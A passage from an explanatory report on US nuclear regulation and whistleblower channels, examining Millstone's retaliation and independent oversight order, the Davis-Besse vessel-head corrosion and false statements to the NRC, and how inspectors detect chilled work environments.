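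The Office of Investigations also becomes a division under the chief inspector. Under the 2024 directive, if its director disagreed with another office about whether to investigate, a deputy executive director above both could settle it. Now the chief inspector oversees both the investigators and the reactor inspectors. This could speed up decisions, but it gives the investigators less independence if a case raises questions about the inspectors' own work.

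The plan moved the staff but set no new time limits for allegations. In April 2026, about three months before the reorganisation began, the NRC's list of directives in this area, *Licensee Oversight Programs*, still showed the January 2024 edition of Management Directive 8.8 as active. That edition assigns duties to the directors of both the enforcement and investigations offices, so at least those passages need revising.

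## What failed at Millstone, and did the ordered repair work?

Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut, became the industry's best-known failure in handling safety concerns even though its workers had most of the channels described so far. Its owner, Northeast Utilities, ran an internal channel called the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program. Workers could also go to the NRC, which received an average of 42 allegations a year about the site over the decade to 1996. NRC reviewers took this as a sign that the company's own channel wasn't working. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to rebuild that channel under an outside monitor before restarting any reactor, an order that agency staff later called unprecedented.

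### Five years of the same diagnosis

The company's managers had plenty of warning. In August 1991, an internal task group blamed the stream of allegations on a lack of respect and trust between employees and management. An outside evaluation in May 1995 found that the old culture had not completely disappeared. In January 1996, another internal study concluded that the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program had never been effective. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), the study found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, that executives had never properly supported the program, and that nobody had carried out earlier recommendations in a coordinated way.

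Meanwhile, technical problems were closing the plant. Engineers had objected to how Millstone handled its spent (used) fuel, which it stored in pools of cooling water, and in March 1996 Time magazine ran a cover story on their dispute with the company. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper by the NRC's top staff official, gives the sequence. In the fall of 1995, NRC investigators found that Unit 1's refuelling practices and pool cooling did not match the safety analysis that described how the plant would operate. The company had shut Unit 1 for refuelling on November 4, and in December the NRC told it to explain, before restarting, how it would comply with its licence. On February 20, 1996, the company shut Unit 2 because debris might have plugged valves in an emergency cooling system. It shut Unit 3 on March 30 over valves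 that did not meet NRC requirements. In June the NRC moved all three units to the watch-list category for plants that should stay closed, so the company needed the Commission's permission to restart them.

The reactors therefore closed because of faulty equipment and paperwork, not because of how managers had treated employees. The NRC inferred a connection: so many deficiencies were coming to light at all three units that some employees must have been reluctant to report them earlier. This is plausible, but a review group that the NRC set up in December 1995 found that the vast majority of the concerns workers did raise had little safety significance. Many still pointed to potentially important faults in procedures, equipment tagging or quality assurance, and a few did matter for safety. A manager who receives dozens of minor complaints may easily stop looking for serious ones.

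The group reviewed records back to 1985 and studied selected workers' cases in depth. It described a workplace where intolerance of dissent had led to repeated retaliation. It listed seven root causes, including managers' reluctance to admit mistakes, and traced them all to a failure of top leadership. In its summary, published by the NRC (1996), the group wrote, "None of the findings of this team are new."

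The review group also criticised the NRC. It found six problem areas in the agency's handling of Millstone allegations, including weak follow-up on retaliation, unclear enforcement and a cumbersome relationship with the Labor Department. It saw an underlying attitude that allegations were a burden and distracted staff from more important work, and thought the same problems might exist across the agency. The NRC had carried out inspections and investigations, substantiated many complaints and penalised the company, but the company's managers had carried on much as before.

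### What the order required

By the autumn of 1996 workers had reason to distrust both the company and its regulator, so the NRC brought in somebody else. Its order of October 24 had four numbered provisions:

1. Within 60 days, the company had to submit a comprehensive plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and begin to carry it out. The plan had to address the root causes that the review group and the company's own investigators had identified.
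2. Within 30 days, the company had to propose an independent organisation to oversee the plan, subject to NRC approval. This monitor would observe the company, audit its handling of concerns, carry out technical reviews and, where necessary, investigate alleged harassment. It needed NRC approval for its own oversight plan. At least once a quarter it had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, and the company had to answer every recommendation.
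3. If a worker brought the monitor a safety concern, it had to encourage the worker to go to the company, and failing that to the NRC. If the worker refused both, it had to take the concern and pass it to the NRC. It could not withhold the worker's identity from the agency.
4. Oversight would continue until the company had shown by its performance, to the NRC's satisfaction, that it had corrected the conditions behind the order.

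The monitor's staff were to have unrestricted access to the site and could not include anyone who had worked on the activities they would oversee. The public could comment on both plans.

The order had force because the company could not restart a reactor until it had complied, and because the fourth provision kept the monitor in place after restart, when the company would have less reason to behave well. But the order did not define how much improvement was enough. The company and the monitor worked out most of the criteria, and NRC staff reviewed them.

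### Building the new program

The company asked a task force of volunteer employees, including union members and contractors, to design the new program, and the task force proposed more than 130 actions. The old program had three or four full-time staff. By April 1998 its replacement had about 25, including about 15 contractors who had experience with such programs elsewhere. A panel of employees that reported to the nuclear division's chief executive oversaw the program and surveyed about 300 people each quarter.

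Finding a monitor took longer than the NRC had planned in its order. In December 1996 the company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, a firm whose members had worked on employee concerns and oversight at other nuclear plants. The NRC checked their résumés, interviewed each member by telephone and required sworn statements that they had no financial ties to the company. It gave conditional approval in April 1997 and approved the oversight plan on July 14, almost nine months after the order. Little Harbor had started work in the meantime, at the risk of having to redo it.

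The company chose and paid Little Harbor. To reduce the conflict of interest, their contract barred Little Harbor from working at any Northeast Utilities site for 12 months after the order closed, so that it would not write flattering reports in the hope of more business. One of Little Harbor's principals, Billie Garde, had spent 15 years following the NRC's treatment of harassment complaints and had often criticised it.

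### How the monitor measured progress

Little Harbor listed 12 attributes of a strong safety culture and graded the plant on each. The grades ran from red, for a significant weakness, through three shades of yellow to green, for world class. Red or the lowest yellow meant that the plant was not ready to restart. It then grouped the attributes under four tests that the company had set itself:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
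- Managers evaluate and resolve them effectively.
- The employee concerns program deals with those that the normal organisation has failed to settle.
- Managers find and fix the parts of the site where people are afraid to speak.

Little Harbor based its grades partly on interviews with 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, chosen from every work group and department. It asked whether they would raise a safety concern and whether they trusted the company to handle it properly. It also read the program's case files, sat in on intake interviews and staff meetings, and reviewed 100 corrective action reports, questioning the priority of only three.

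In May 1997 Little Harbor told the company that the comprehensive plan did not clearly define success or how to measure it. In July it reported that the program's staff were not following their own manual or resolving concerns consistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in them. The company made changes, and by December Little Harbor judged the program effective. By April 1998, 88 percent of the program users Little Harbor had contacted said they would use the program again.

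The monitoring had weaknesses. NRC staff found that Little Harbor's first quarterly report consisted of references to slides from earlier meetings, and that until early 1998 it had not formally tracked the company's answers to its recommendations. By the end of March 1998, Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations. It had fully accepted the company's responses to 43 and accepted another 24 while continuing to watch the results. Forty needed further evaluation, and the company had not yet answered four. Little Harbor still supported restart, so it evidently did not consider the unresolved items reasons to keep the reactor closed.

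The NRC relied heavily on the work of the monitor, Little Harbor. The agency's own evaluators read 18 case files, found the investigations unbiased and the conclusions well supported, and noted minor faults, such as one case the program had closed too early. But they did not repeat the interviews. At a Commission hearing in January 1999, Chairman Shirley Jackson asked whether this meant the staff had done no independent verification. The project manager, Helen Pastis, replied that the staff had talked to some employees, but not enough to draw statistical conclusions, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999). The staff had also sent a retired NRC allegations specialist to the site about every three weeks. His visits gave the agency some observations of its own, but it still learned what the workforce thought mainly from Little Harbor and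 the company's surveys.

### The summer of 1997

The new arrangements were tested before they were complete. In July 1997 managers disciplined current and former members of the training department, who alleged retaliation. In July and August the company took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. On August 7 the nuclear division's chief executive issued a policy promising that anyone could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

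Little Harbor investigated both cases and issued formal reports. The company decided that its treatment of the two contractors had been inappropriate, reversed it and took steps to make amends. It also recognised that managers could impose discipline without adequate review, and set up an Executive Review Board to check proposed penalties. The board included the vice president of operations and the heads of human resources and contracts. It reviewed written reprimands, suspensions, demotions, removals and dismissals of both employees and contractors. In each case it looked for signs of retaliation or a likely chilling effect on colleagues.

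Callan treated these incidents as evidence that managers would now admit mistakes and act promptly. That is partly fair, since the old management had been notorious for doing neither. But the written plan had not prevented the original action against the contractors, which came nine months after the order, under new leaders who knew the NRC was watching. The change was that an outsider investigated within months and the company backed down.

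The NRC was slower, and its enforcement action was still pending in January 1999, about 18 months after the valve case. The staff did not expect to issue it until the Commission had decided whether to end the oversight, so the commissioners would vote without knowing the outcome of the agency's best-documented retaliation case from the recovery period.

### Permission to restart

On April 24, 1998, NRC staff concluded in SECY-98-090 that the employee concerns program and the work environment were good enough for Unit 3 to restart. The paper also gave the number of concerns workers had taken to each channel.

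| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Substantiated by April 1998 | 14 | 10 |
| Still open | 21 | 24 |
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Substantiated | 53 | 109 |

Millstone's 74 allegations in 1997 were the most for any US nuclear plant site that year. NRC staff did not see this as a sign of failure, because managers were urging people to speak up and other sites had also kept receiving many allegations after improving their programs. Workers took 1.4 concerns to the company for every allegation to the NRC in 1996 and 2.7 in 1997, which supports the staff's view because more workers were evidently willing to raise concerns internally.

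In January 1999 the staff cited a substantial fall in allegations over the previous four to five months as proof that the work environment was healthy, though they also treated a high count as harmless. Either interpretation may be right, but the count is weak evidence when they treat neither a high nor a low number as a sign of trouble.

Another indicator was the company's list of "focus areas", parts of the site where people might be afraid to raise concerns. The company cut the list from 33 areas in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998. NRC staff noticed that the company had stopped adding groups whose problems it caught early, and warned that the number might no longer be useful.

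In May 1998, the Commission accepted the staff's judgment on condition that Little Harbor stay. It authorised Unit 3's restart on June 15, and the unit started up in July.

### The argument over ending the oversight

Six months later the staff recommended closing the order. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (SECY-99-010), based the recommendation on the roughly seven months since the staff had endorsed restart, during which Little Harbor had played little part in running things. An NRC team visited in August 1998 and listed eight matters to follow up, including a coming reorganisation of management and the lack of a plan for oversight after the monitor left. The team returned in October and found adequate progress overall, though it was too early to judge a plan to move some of the program's cases to human resources. Travers conceded that there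 was "still some fragility" in the arrangements.

Little Harbor agreed that its oversight could end. Its president, John Beck, told the commissioners that the firm had once proposed ending the oversight when its presence no longer made a difference, and that Millstone had now reached that point. The company offered to keep Little Harbor on for quarterly assessments, which the firm would give to the NRC and the public at the same time as to management. This meant waiving the 12-month ban on future work. The NRC staff did not object, because they thought the firm had proved its independence and local people wanted it to stay. But because the parties could waive the ban just as it took effect, it gave less protection than it had seemed to when they signed it.

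Just before the hearing, the NRC's inspector general had criticised how agency staff handled harassment complaints at Millstone. John Markowicz, vice chairman of Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, linked the report to the company's discharge of 104 employees in January 1996 and told the hearing that the report had cost the agency much of the trust it had begun to regain locally. He said that at a public meeting eight days earlier, a Millstone employee had said in front of managers, NRC staff and the press that the program had not dealt with his concerns. Markowicz thought that perhaps 5 percent of the workforce remained reluctant to use the program and might now be equally reluctant to call the NRC. He asked the Commission to keep Little Harbor on call, rather than there full time, under a relaxed order until Unit 2 had restarted, the reorganisation was over and the agency had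 answered the inspector general.

Speakers from an employee group were more positive and said that workers trusted managers to listen. One of them, an instructor hired in 1997, said he had felt able to raise a safety issue since his first day. These speakers may not have been typical, because they were volunteers and another of them had just accepted a management job. The company's own survey from December 1998 covered more of the site, and 84.7 percent of respondents thought Millstone had a healthy environment for raising concerns.

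The commissioners voted four to one to close the order. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that Chairman Jackson accepted that the plant had improved but objected that the staff were relying partly on future audits by Little Harbor to justify removing the only legal requirement to hold them. She wanted to write the audits into a modified order or the plant's licence until Unit 2's future was clear and the reorganisation was complete. The majority preferred to let the company show that it would keep its word, and asked the staff for a plan of future inspections. The Commission issued its decision on March 9, 1999, a little over 28 months after the order.

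Jackson had the better argument on the evidence available that day. A company has more reason to keep a promise to pay for audits while the regulator is still deciding whether to let another reactor start than it does afterwards.

### What happened next

The company kept its promise, at least for the first year. The Commission authorised Unit 2's restart in April 1999, and the reactor returned to service in May. The company permanently retired Unit 1. Between July 1999 and February 2000, NRC inspectors completed three more inspections of the program and work environment. Between October and February, Little Harbor spent almost four weeks on site, spoke to more than 80 people, over half of whom had asked to talk, and read every recent case file involving alleged retaliation.

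Garde told the state council that she had found only one person who hesitated to raise a nuclear safety concern, and that even he was willing to go to the program or the NRC, according to the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council's *Verbatim Proceedings* (2000). The program asked its users why they had not gone to their managers. In 1998, 5.7 percent cited fear of retaliation, compared with about 2 percent in 1999 and none in the latest quarter. Most now said they doubted that their managers would resolve the issue. These figures are encouraging, but they exclude anyone too frightened to approach the program.

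Workers were raising more complaints about pay, schedules and the reorganisation, particularly in the maintenance department. Most of the supervisors the company had trained during the recovery had moved on, and the latest incidents tended to involve new supervisors who had missed the training or not absorbed it. Garde advised the company to keep repeating the training.

### Which part did the work?

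An internal program was clearly not enough. Millstone had one throughout the years of retaliation, and the company repeatedly documented the program's faults in its own studies. Ordinary enforcement did not work either, since the NRC had cited and penalised the company for years without changing how its managers behaved.

New managers mattered more. Northeast Utilities began replacing much of its nuclear leadership in late 1996 and borrowed experienced managers from other companies. Executives who wanted to hide problems could probably have outlasted any program. But the new team was already in charge when the company punished the valve contractors, and it took an outside investigation and public embarrassment for the team to discover that its controls on discipline were inadequate.

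The company was under pressure to improve because its three closed reactors earned nothing and could not reopen without the Commission's approval. NRC staff considered the company's support for the work environment weak until late November 1997, with vacancies unfilled and nobody in particular accountable. In early December, just as the NRC's evaluation team was arriving, the company set up a formal organisation and filled the posts. The timing doesn't prove that the company made these changes because of the restart decision, but the decision probably played some part.

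Pressure alone would have rewarded the company for looking reformed, and Little Harbor was most useful in countering this. It found faults in the plan and the program that the company then corrected, investigated particular cases while the people involved were still on site, and gave workers someone to talk to other than their employer or the NRC. Markowicz, who thought the monitor only "semi-independent", still credited the combination of the NRC's order and an independent contractor, and told the commissioners that the company was now closing cases in 35 days.

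The company changed its program, managers and oversight while the reactors were shut, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement. The best evidence that the repair worked comes from after the restarts. By February 2000, both remaining reactors had been running for months, the order was no longer in force, and workers were still raising safety concerns, so the improvement had lasted beyond the threat of staying closed. But Little Harbor was still visiting and the NRC was still giving the site extra attention, so it was not yet clear whether the improvement would last without outside monitoring.

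The repair was also expensive. In addition to the program's 25 staff, the company had about 15 people coordinating its work on the safety-conscious environment, along with the employee panel, the review board and the monitor. John Carlin, the vice president in charge, had worked at four other utilities and told the Commission that the processes were well beyond anything he had seen there. Lee Olivier, the chief nuclear officer, called them effective but slow and cumbersome. Garde hoped that the company would begin to dismantle these arrangements over the next two years, as its newly trained supervisors and managers became able to settle problems themselves.

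## Why did the reporting channels miss the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and what changed afterwards?

At Millstone, managers punished some of the workers who raised concerns. Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, failed in a different way. A reporting channel depends on somebody recognising that something is wrong, and for years the people who saw signs of a dangerous fault at Davis-Besse mostly treated them as a cleaning problem. Employees photographed the evidence and, by one account, showed it to an NRC inspector about two years before anybody understood what it meant.

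### A hole in the reactor vessel head

On February 16, 2002, the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, shut down the reactor to refuel it and check its nozzles for cracks. The nozzles are vertical tubes that pass through the reactor vessel head, a steel cap, six inches thick and 18 feet across, on the vessel that holds the fuel. Three had cracked all the way through. Sound steel would have held a nozzle in place, but in early March, while workers were repairing one of the three, it tipped over until it rested against its neighbour, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

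Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through the cracks, and the acid had eaten through the full thickness of the steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining still held back the pressurised water. The lining was less than half an inch thick, was not designed for that purpose, and had started to bulge.

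If the lining had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), called the corrosion the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC later made a rough estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed.

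### What people did with the warnings

The NRC's inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. One early sign was a rise in unexplained coolant loss, from no more than about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998 to as much as 0.8 gallons afterwards. FirstEnergy shut down the plant in 1999 and repaired a faulty valve, and the NRC judged the repair effective. But the reactor still lost 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after the repair, at least twice the rate before mid-1998.

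NRC rules allowed up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage but none from the reactor vessel and the other parts that hold in the coolant, so the source of the leak mattered more than its size. The NRC did not press FirstEnergy to find the source because total unexplained leakage was well under the limit. The company later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute.

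Boric acid was also collecting around the reactor building. Before 1998 the building's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning. Between late 1998 and May 2001 workers cleaned them 28 times, and the company made the cleaning routine maintenance. Nobody cleaned them again until the 2002 shutdown, when workers removed 15 five-gallon buckets of acid.

The building's radiation monitors normally needed new filters once a month. From 1998 to 2002, acid clogged the monitors and disabled them hundreds of times. The filters also picked up dark particles of iron oxide, which forms when carbon steel corrodes. FirstEnergy searched hard for the cause but didn't find it. In 1999, NRC inspectors called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel."

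The clearest warning came during the refuelling shutdown of 2000, when a company report included photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the report to one of the plant's two resident inspectors. The inspector didn't remember seeing it but had no reason to doubt the official's account. He told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant and had assumed the company would deal with the head before restarting the plant. The other inspector thought he might have read the report too, and said he would have relied on the company's plan to clean the head. FirstEnergy never finished the cleaning, although its work orders and later reports indicated that it had.

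That inaccurate record may have done more harm than no record would have, because anyone who read it had a reason to stop looking.

Information travelled no better inside the NRC. The resident inspectors knew about the signs of leakage but not that they could indicate a corroding vessel head, so they didn't raise an alarm. The specialists who might have recognised the danger never heard about those signs. The regional supervisor whose staff oversaw the 2000 shutdown told the NRC's inspector general that he hadn't known about the acid in the coolers and filters. The regional inspector who covered the company's check of the head that year didn't know about the NRC's letters to the industry on acid corrosion.

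The NRC's regional office had unfilled posts and was busy with plants it considered worse. Davis-Besse had a reputation as a good performer, so it received less scrutiny. In April 2000 the NRC adopted the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting reactors and rating them by colour. Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best, until workers found the cavity. The new process also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the leaks and acid no longer appeared in them.

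### Seven more weeks

The NRC had one more chance to stop the reactor. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, which could make a nozzle snap off. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for Davis-Besse's next refuelling shutdown, due on March 31, 2002.

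NRC staff had good reasons to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September the staff judged that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they applied, and drafted an order to shut it down. But the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for violating the rule against leaks, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the reactor down.

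In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and have a specific operator ready to start emergency cooling. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing." NRC managers asked their staff whether the later date worried them. Some were concerned, but none said a nozzle was likely to break off. The agency accepted the offer within days and learned only later that the operator would also have other duties.

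The NRC had also estimated the chance of a nozzle crack causing a serious loss of coolant, at 1 in 50 per year. It used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under the guidance the staff were using, the NRC would generally refuse any change that added 1 in 100,000 per year or more to that risk, so its estimate was over five times the limit.

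Consultants working for GAO thought even this risk estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion, and they criticised the NRC for not calculating the estimate's uncertainty. NRC officials replied that the risk would last only seven weeks and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. But the agency did not write down its reasons when it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy an explanation.

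The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had decided to wait largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the records to settle the question. GAO did not call the decision wrong, given how little the NRC knew at the time, but it criticized the process. That criticism seems fair, because the NRC demanded near-certainty before it would act against the company but accepted much weaker evidence from the company for waiting.

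### Was it fear?

Fear explains much less of the failure at Davis-Besse than at Millstone. The plant's ombudsman program for raising concerns had weaknesses. In one case, a worker sent to repair an air conditioner in the reactor building did not get a respirator, although he said he was worried about inhaling acid residue. Frightened workers may also have kept quiet about problems that nobody recorded. But employees recorded the acid on the vessel head, and there is no sign that anyone had to take a risk to do so.

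A better explanation is that people got used to the signs, because each new clog or deposit looked like the last one, which had done no obvious harm. An NRC lessons learned task force reported in September 2002 that FirstEnergy had dealt with symptoms, such as acid deposits, without finding the source of the leaks. It also criticised the company for tolerating faulty equipment for long periods, and senior managers for not asking about the inspection and cleaning of the head.

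Pressure to produce electricity made this habit easier to keep. Workers couldn't remove all the acid from the head because the restart schedule limited their time. They could see and clean the head only through small openings that employees called "mouse-holes," and FirstEnergy had put off enlarging the access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. The plant also routinely restarted with leaking valves.

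The corrective action program should have connected the warning signs, but employees who reported an equipment problem often had to solve it, so some problems were never entered. Staff had to divide their attention among the rest, since a typical plant produces several thousand such reports a year.

Ignorance also played a part, but the NRC and the industry had less excuse for it because they had known for decades that boric acid could corrode steel. An industry study in the late 1980s found that it could eat away up to four inches a year. In 1993 they considered whether cracked nozzles could lead to severe corrosion of the head, and concluded that someone would notice the leak before that happened. The task force called the damage preventable. It blamed the plant for not giving safety issues enough attention, and the NRC for not using what it already knew.

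None of this evidence is ideal. Because federal investigators were still looking into FirstEnergy's role, GAO did not evaluate it and relied on other reviews for its account of the company's failings. In early 2003, outside specialists hired by FirstEnergy evaluated the plant's safety culture. They surveyed 661 people, about 80 percent of the site, interviewed 88 and watched more than 50 activities. By then everybody on site knew about the hole, so their work is better evidence about the repair of that culture than about what people thought in 2000.

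### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

Some of the information that reached the NRC in 2001 was false, so habit and ignorance do not fully explain the failure. In January 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to defer a criminal prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations while trying to persuade the NRC that the plant could safely run past December 31, 2001. The NRC separately fined the company $5.45 million, which the agency's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes as the largest fine in its history.

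Prosecutors charged three individuals, David Geisen, Rodney Cook and the engineer Andrew Siemaszko, with concealing information from the NRC and making false statements. Cook was acquitted. Geisen and Siemaszko were convicted and each received three years' probation, with fines of $7,500 and $4,500 respectively. An appeals court upheld both convictions in July 2010.

The NRC had also banned both men from nuclear work for five years. Geisen challenged his ban and won, because an NRC licensing board was not persuaded that he knew the information was false. That is hard to reconcile with the jury's verdict, since the board needed only to find that he more likely than not knew. Siemaszko accepted his ban in June 2009, so no board ruled on the NRC's evidence against him.

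### Earning the restart

The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, more than half of it for replacement electricity. The company installed a new vessel head and replaced the plant's management. Item 4.b of the NRC oversight panel's restart checklist required evidence that the company had corrected its management and human failings.

In March 2003 an employee concerns program replaced the ombudsman. The NRC (2004) sent a team to examine it, including John Beck, Millstone's former monitor, and another veteran of that plant's recovery. The team called the new program a significant improvement, and by December its investigations matched the best in the industry. But experienced contractors were responsible for much of this, and they had left by the time the team reported. The program's manager had limited experience and had just taken on FirstEnergy's two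 other sites. Staff had also been advising managers on proposed personnel actions, which made them look less independent to workers who might want to complain about such an action.

The team's most worrying finding concerned how the program handled repeated complaints. More than ten people reported that somebody was discouraging workers from filing condition reports, the entries that feed the corrective action program. Investigators looked at each complaint separately, substantiated none of them, and never asked why so many people were making the same one. They handled several complaints about fear within one contractor's workforce the same way. A similar mistake had hidden the corrosion, when plant staff cleaned up each deposit without asking why the deposits kept coming back.

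Like Millstone, FirstEnergy set up a management committee to review proposed penalties against workers. The committee's charter defined penalties broadly, but in practice the committee did not routinely review reassignments or decisions to withdraw a worker's qualifications. It did not review penalties imposed by contractors at all, though NRC inspectors knew from other plants that these could damage the working environment.

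Early surveys were encouraging. When the plant's quality assurance staff interviewed 88 people in early 2003, over 95 percent believed management wanted them to report problems, and all but one said they would use the corrective action program. About 80 percent thought concerns had been effectively resolved.

In a company survey that November, about 17 percent of employees and contractors thought management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues. Answers had become more negative since March in operations, plant engineering and quality assurance, and to a lesser extent in maintenance. These departments were among the most important for running the reactor safely, and the NRC team refused to recommend closing item 4.b until it understood why the answers had worsened.

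In January 2004 the NRC interviewed 75 people individually, mostly from those four departments, and held six group discussions (NRC 2004). The main complaint was exhaustion. Of those interviewed individually, 81 percent said that working six or more 12-hour shifts a week had affected them, and about half said it had affected their ability to do their jobs. Some scheduled critical tasks early in the day because they feared making mistakes when tired. Forty-five percent thought the work schedule was unrealistic, while 32 percent thought it was on target.

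Managers had made things worse by failing to explain their decisions. They rearranged the operating crews after problems in a test, and some workers took this as retaliation. Others described managers' comments as intimidating. Most interviewees knew little about the employee concerns program, which was by then about ten months old. But the inspectors found that workers were strongly focused on safety, and they found no lapses in performance that they could attribute to the drop in morale.

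FirstEnergy cut working hours on January 20. The oversight panel closed item 4.b on February 5, and the NRC approved the restart in March. Sixteen days was too short to tell whether shorter hours had restored people's trust, and the company planned to wait until the second quarter to check whether its fixes had worked. The panel relied mainly on the improvement since 2002 and on continued supervision after the restart.

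The restart order required yearly assessments by outside organisations for five years, and the NRC reviewed 20 independent assessments before it ended its extra inspections in 2009. In 2010, FirstEnergy found flaws in 24 nozzles on the replacement head. The acid had not weakened the steel this time, but the NRC still made the company replace the head again in 2011. FirstEnergy found the flaws through inspections that the NRC had made compulsory after 2002, so the episode is better evidence for those inspections than for a change in culture.

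### Can a regulator inspect a culture?

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, the task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. None of the 51 called for a way to assess a plant's safety culture directly, though the task force did want inspectors to pay more attention to whether workers felt free to raise concerns. The NRC responded by telling inspectors to review all of a plant's reports on its condition, look for trends, and look back five years for recurring problems. Such a review might well have exposed the pattern at Davis-Besse.

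GAO thought this was not enough, because inspectors would still see only the results of a poor culture, after the damage was done. It recommended that the NRC track signs of a weakening commitment to safety as an early warning. The NRC refused, arguing that judgments about culture were too subjective and that getting involved in how a company organised itself would amount to managing the plant. The commissioners had taken a similar position in 1998, when they decided to infer the quality of management from a plant's overall performance. That method missed the problems at Davis-Besse, whose ratings were good throughout the years when the head was corroding.

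GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to monitor trends without telling companies how to organise themselves. It pointed out that Brazil, Canada, Finland, Sweden and the UK already assessed safety culture at their plants or reviewed the plants' own assessments. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety also wanted the agency to develop a method for assessing safety culture.

The NRC later moved towards GAO's position. By 2014 it had concluded that a weak safety culture was among the root causes of the corrosion, and had changed the Reactor Oversight Process so that inspections and ratings would better detect weak safety cultures.

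The work at Davis-Besse gives each side some support. FirstEnergy's method for grading its culture supports the NRC's worry about subjectivity. Managers from 21 parts of the site rated their own areas from red to green, and the company revised the instructions ten times. At one stage it averaged the scores, which could have hidden a serious weakness behind several trivial strengths. It stopped averaging them after NRC inspectors objected.

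But the November 2003 survey did much of what GAO had in mind. It showed which departments were under strain, and follow-up interviews explained why, before inspectors could find any effect on the plant's performance. The interviews also identified a specific problem the company could fix, the number of hours its employees were working.

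## What does the regulator do when workers are afraid to speak?

The NRC calls a work environment "chilled" when something has made a group of employees less willing to report safety or regulatory concerns. Fear alone breaks no NRC rule, so the agency usually can't fine anyone for it. It has to find out that workers are afraid and get the company to act.

### How inspectors look for fear

NRC inspectors have reviewed work environments during routine inspections since at least 2001, and the agency expanded those reviews after Davis-Besse. Inspectors now follow the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), also called Inspection Procedure 71152, which took effect on September 1, 2026. Most of the procedure concerns how well a plant finds and fixes its own faults, and an appendix covers whether employees feel free to report them.

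The regulator's main method is to interview workers, either one at a time or, if the inspector has the right training, in focus groups of at least eight to ten people at the same supervisory level. Most interviewees should be ordinary workers from a range of departments, and they can include contractors who have been on site for six months or more. The suggested questions include whether workers know of anyone who got a negative reaction from a manager for raising a safety issue, and whether they trust the employee concerns program to protect confidentiality. Inspectors can also ask how management reacts when a safety concern delays the schedule, which workers can answer without accusing anyone of retaliation.

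Before the interviews, inspectors look at the plant's surveys, its employee concerns files and the allegations the NRC has received. They check whether several people in one work group hesitate to take concerns to certain managers, and whether allegations have jumped to, for example, twice the industry average. Heavy overtime is another warning sign, since exhausted workers may not report a fault if fixing it would give them more to do.

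Allegation counts are hard to interpret, although they are easy to track. The figures below, from the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, cover allegations from current or former employees and contractors and from anonymous sources.

| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades (Michigan) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| St. Lucie (Florida) | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
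| Watts Bar (Tennessee) | 7 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

At TVA's Watts Bar plant, the count fell by more than half in 2024 and had doubled again by September 2026, but the numbers are so small that a few unhappy people could account for either change. The jump at St. Lucie is harder to explain that way. Inspectors interviewed more than 75 employees there in 2024, according to WLRN's *Florida nuclear plant workers were too afraid to report safety concerns* (2025), and heard about several widely known incidents in which senior managers' reactions to safety concerns "could be perceived as retaliation". Most of the operations staff said they were reluctant to take a concern above their direct supervisor. Some employees feared that the online system might record their IP addresses even if they complained anonymously, so they went through a union representative instead.

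The inspectors also found two mechanical problems at St. Lucie that managers had left unaddressed for years, one of which caused an emergency shutdown. WLRN's reporting does not establish that fear caused the neglect. An expert for the state's consumer advocate pointed to staffing cuts by the owner, Florida Power & Light, which had eliminated about a quarter of the jobs at its two nuclear plants in a few years. The company defended its management. Allegations from the site have since fallen to a handful, but that alone doesn't show that workers are no longer afraid.

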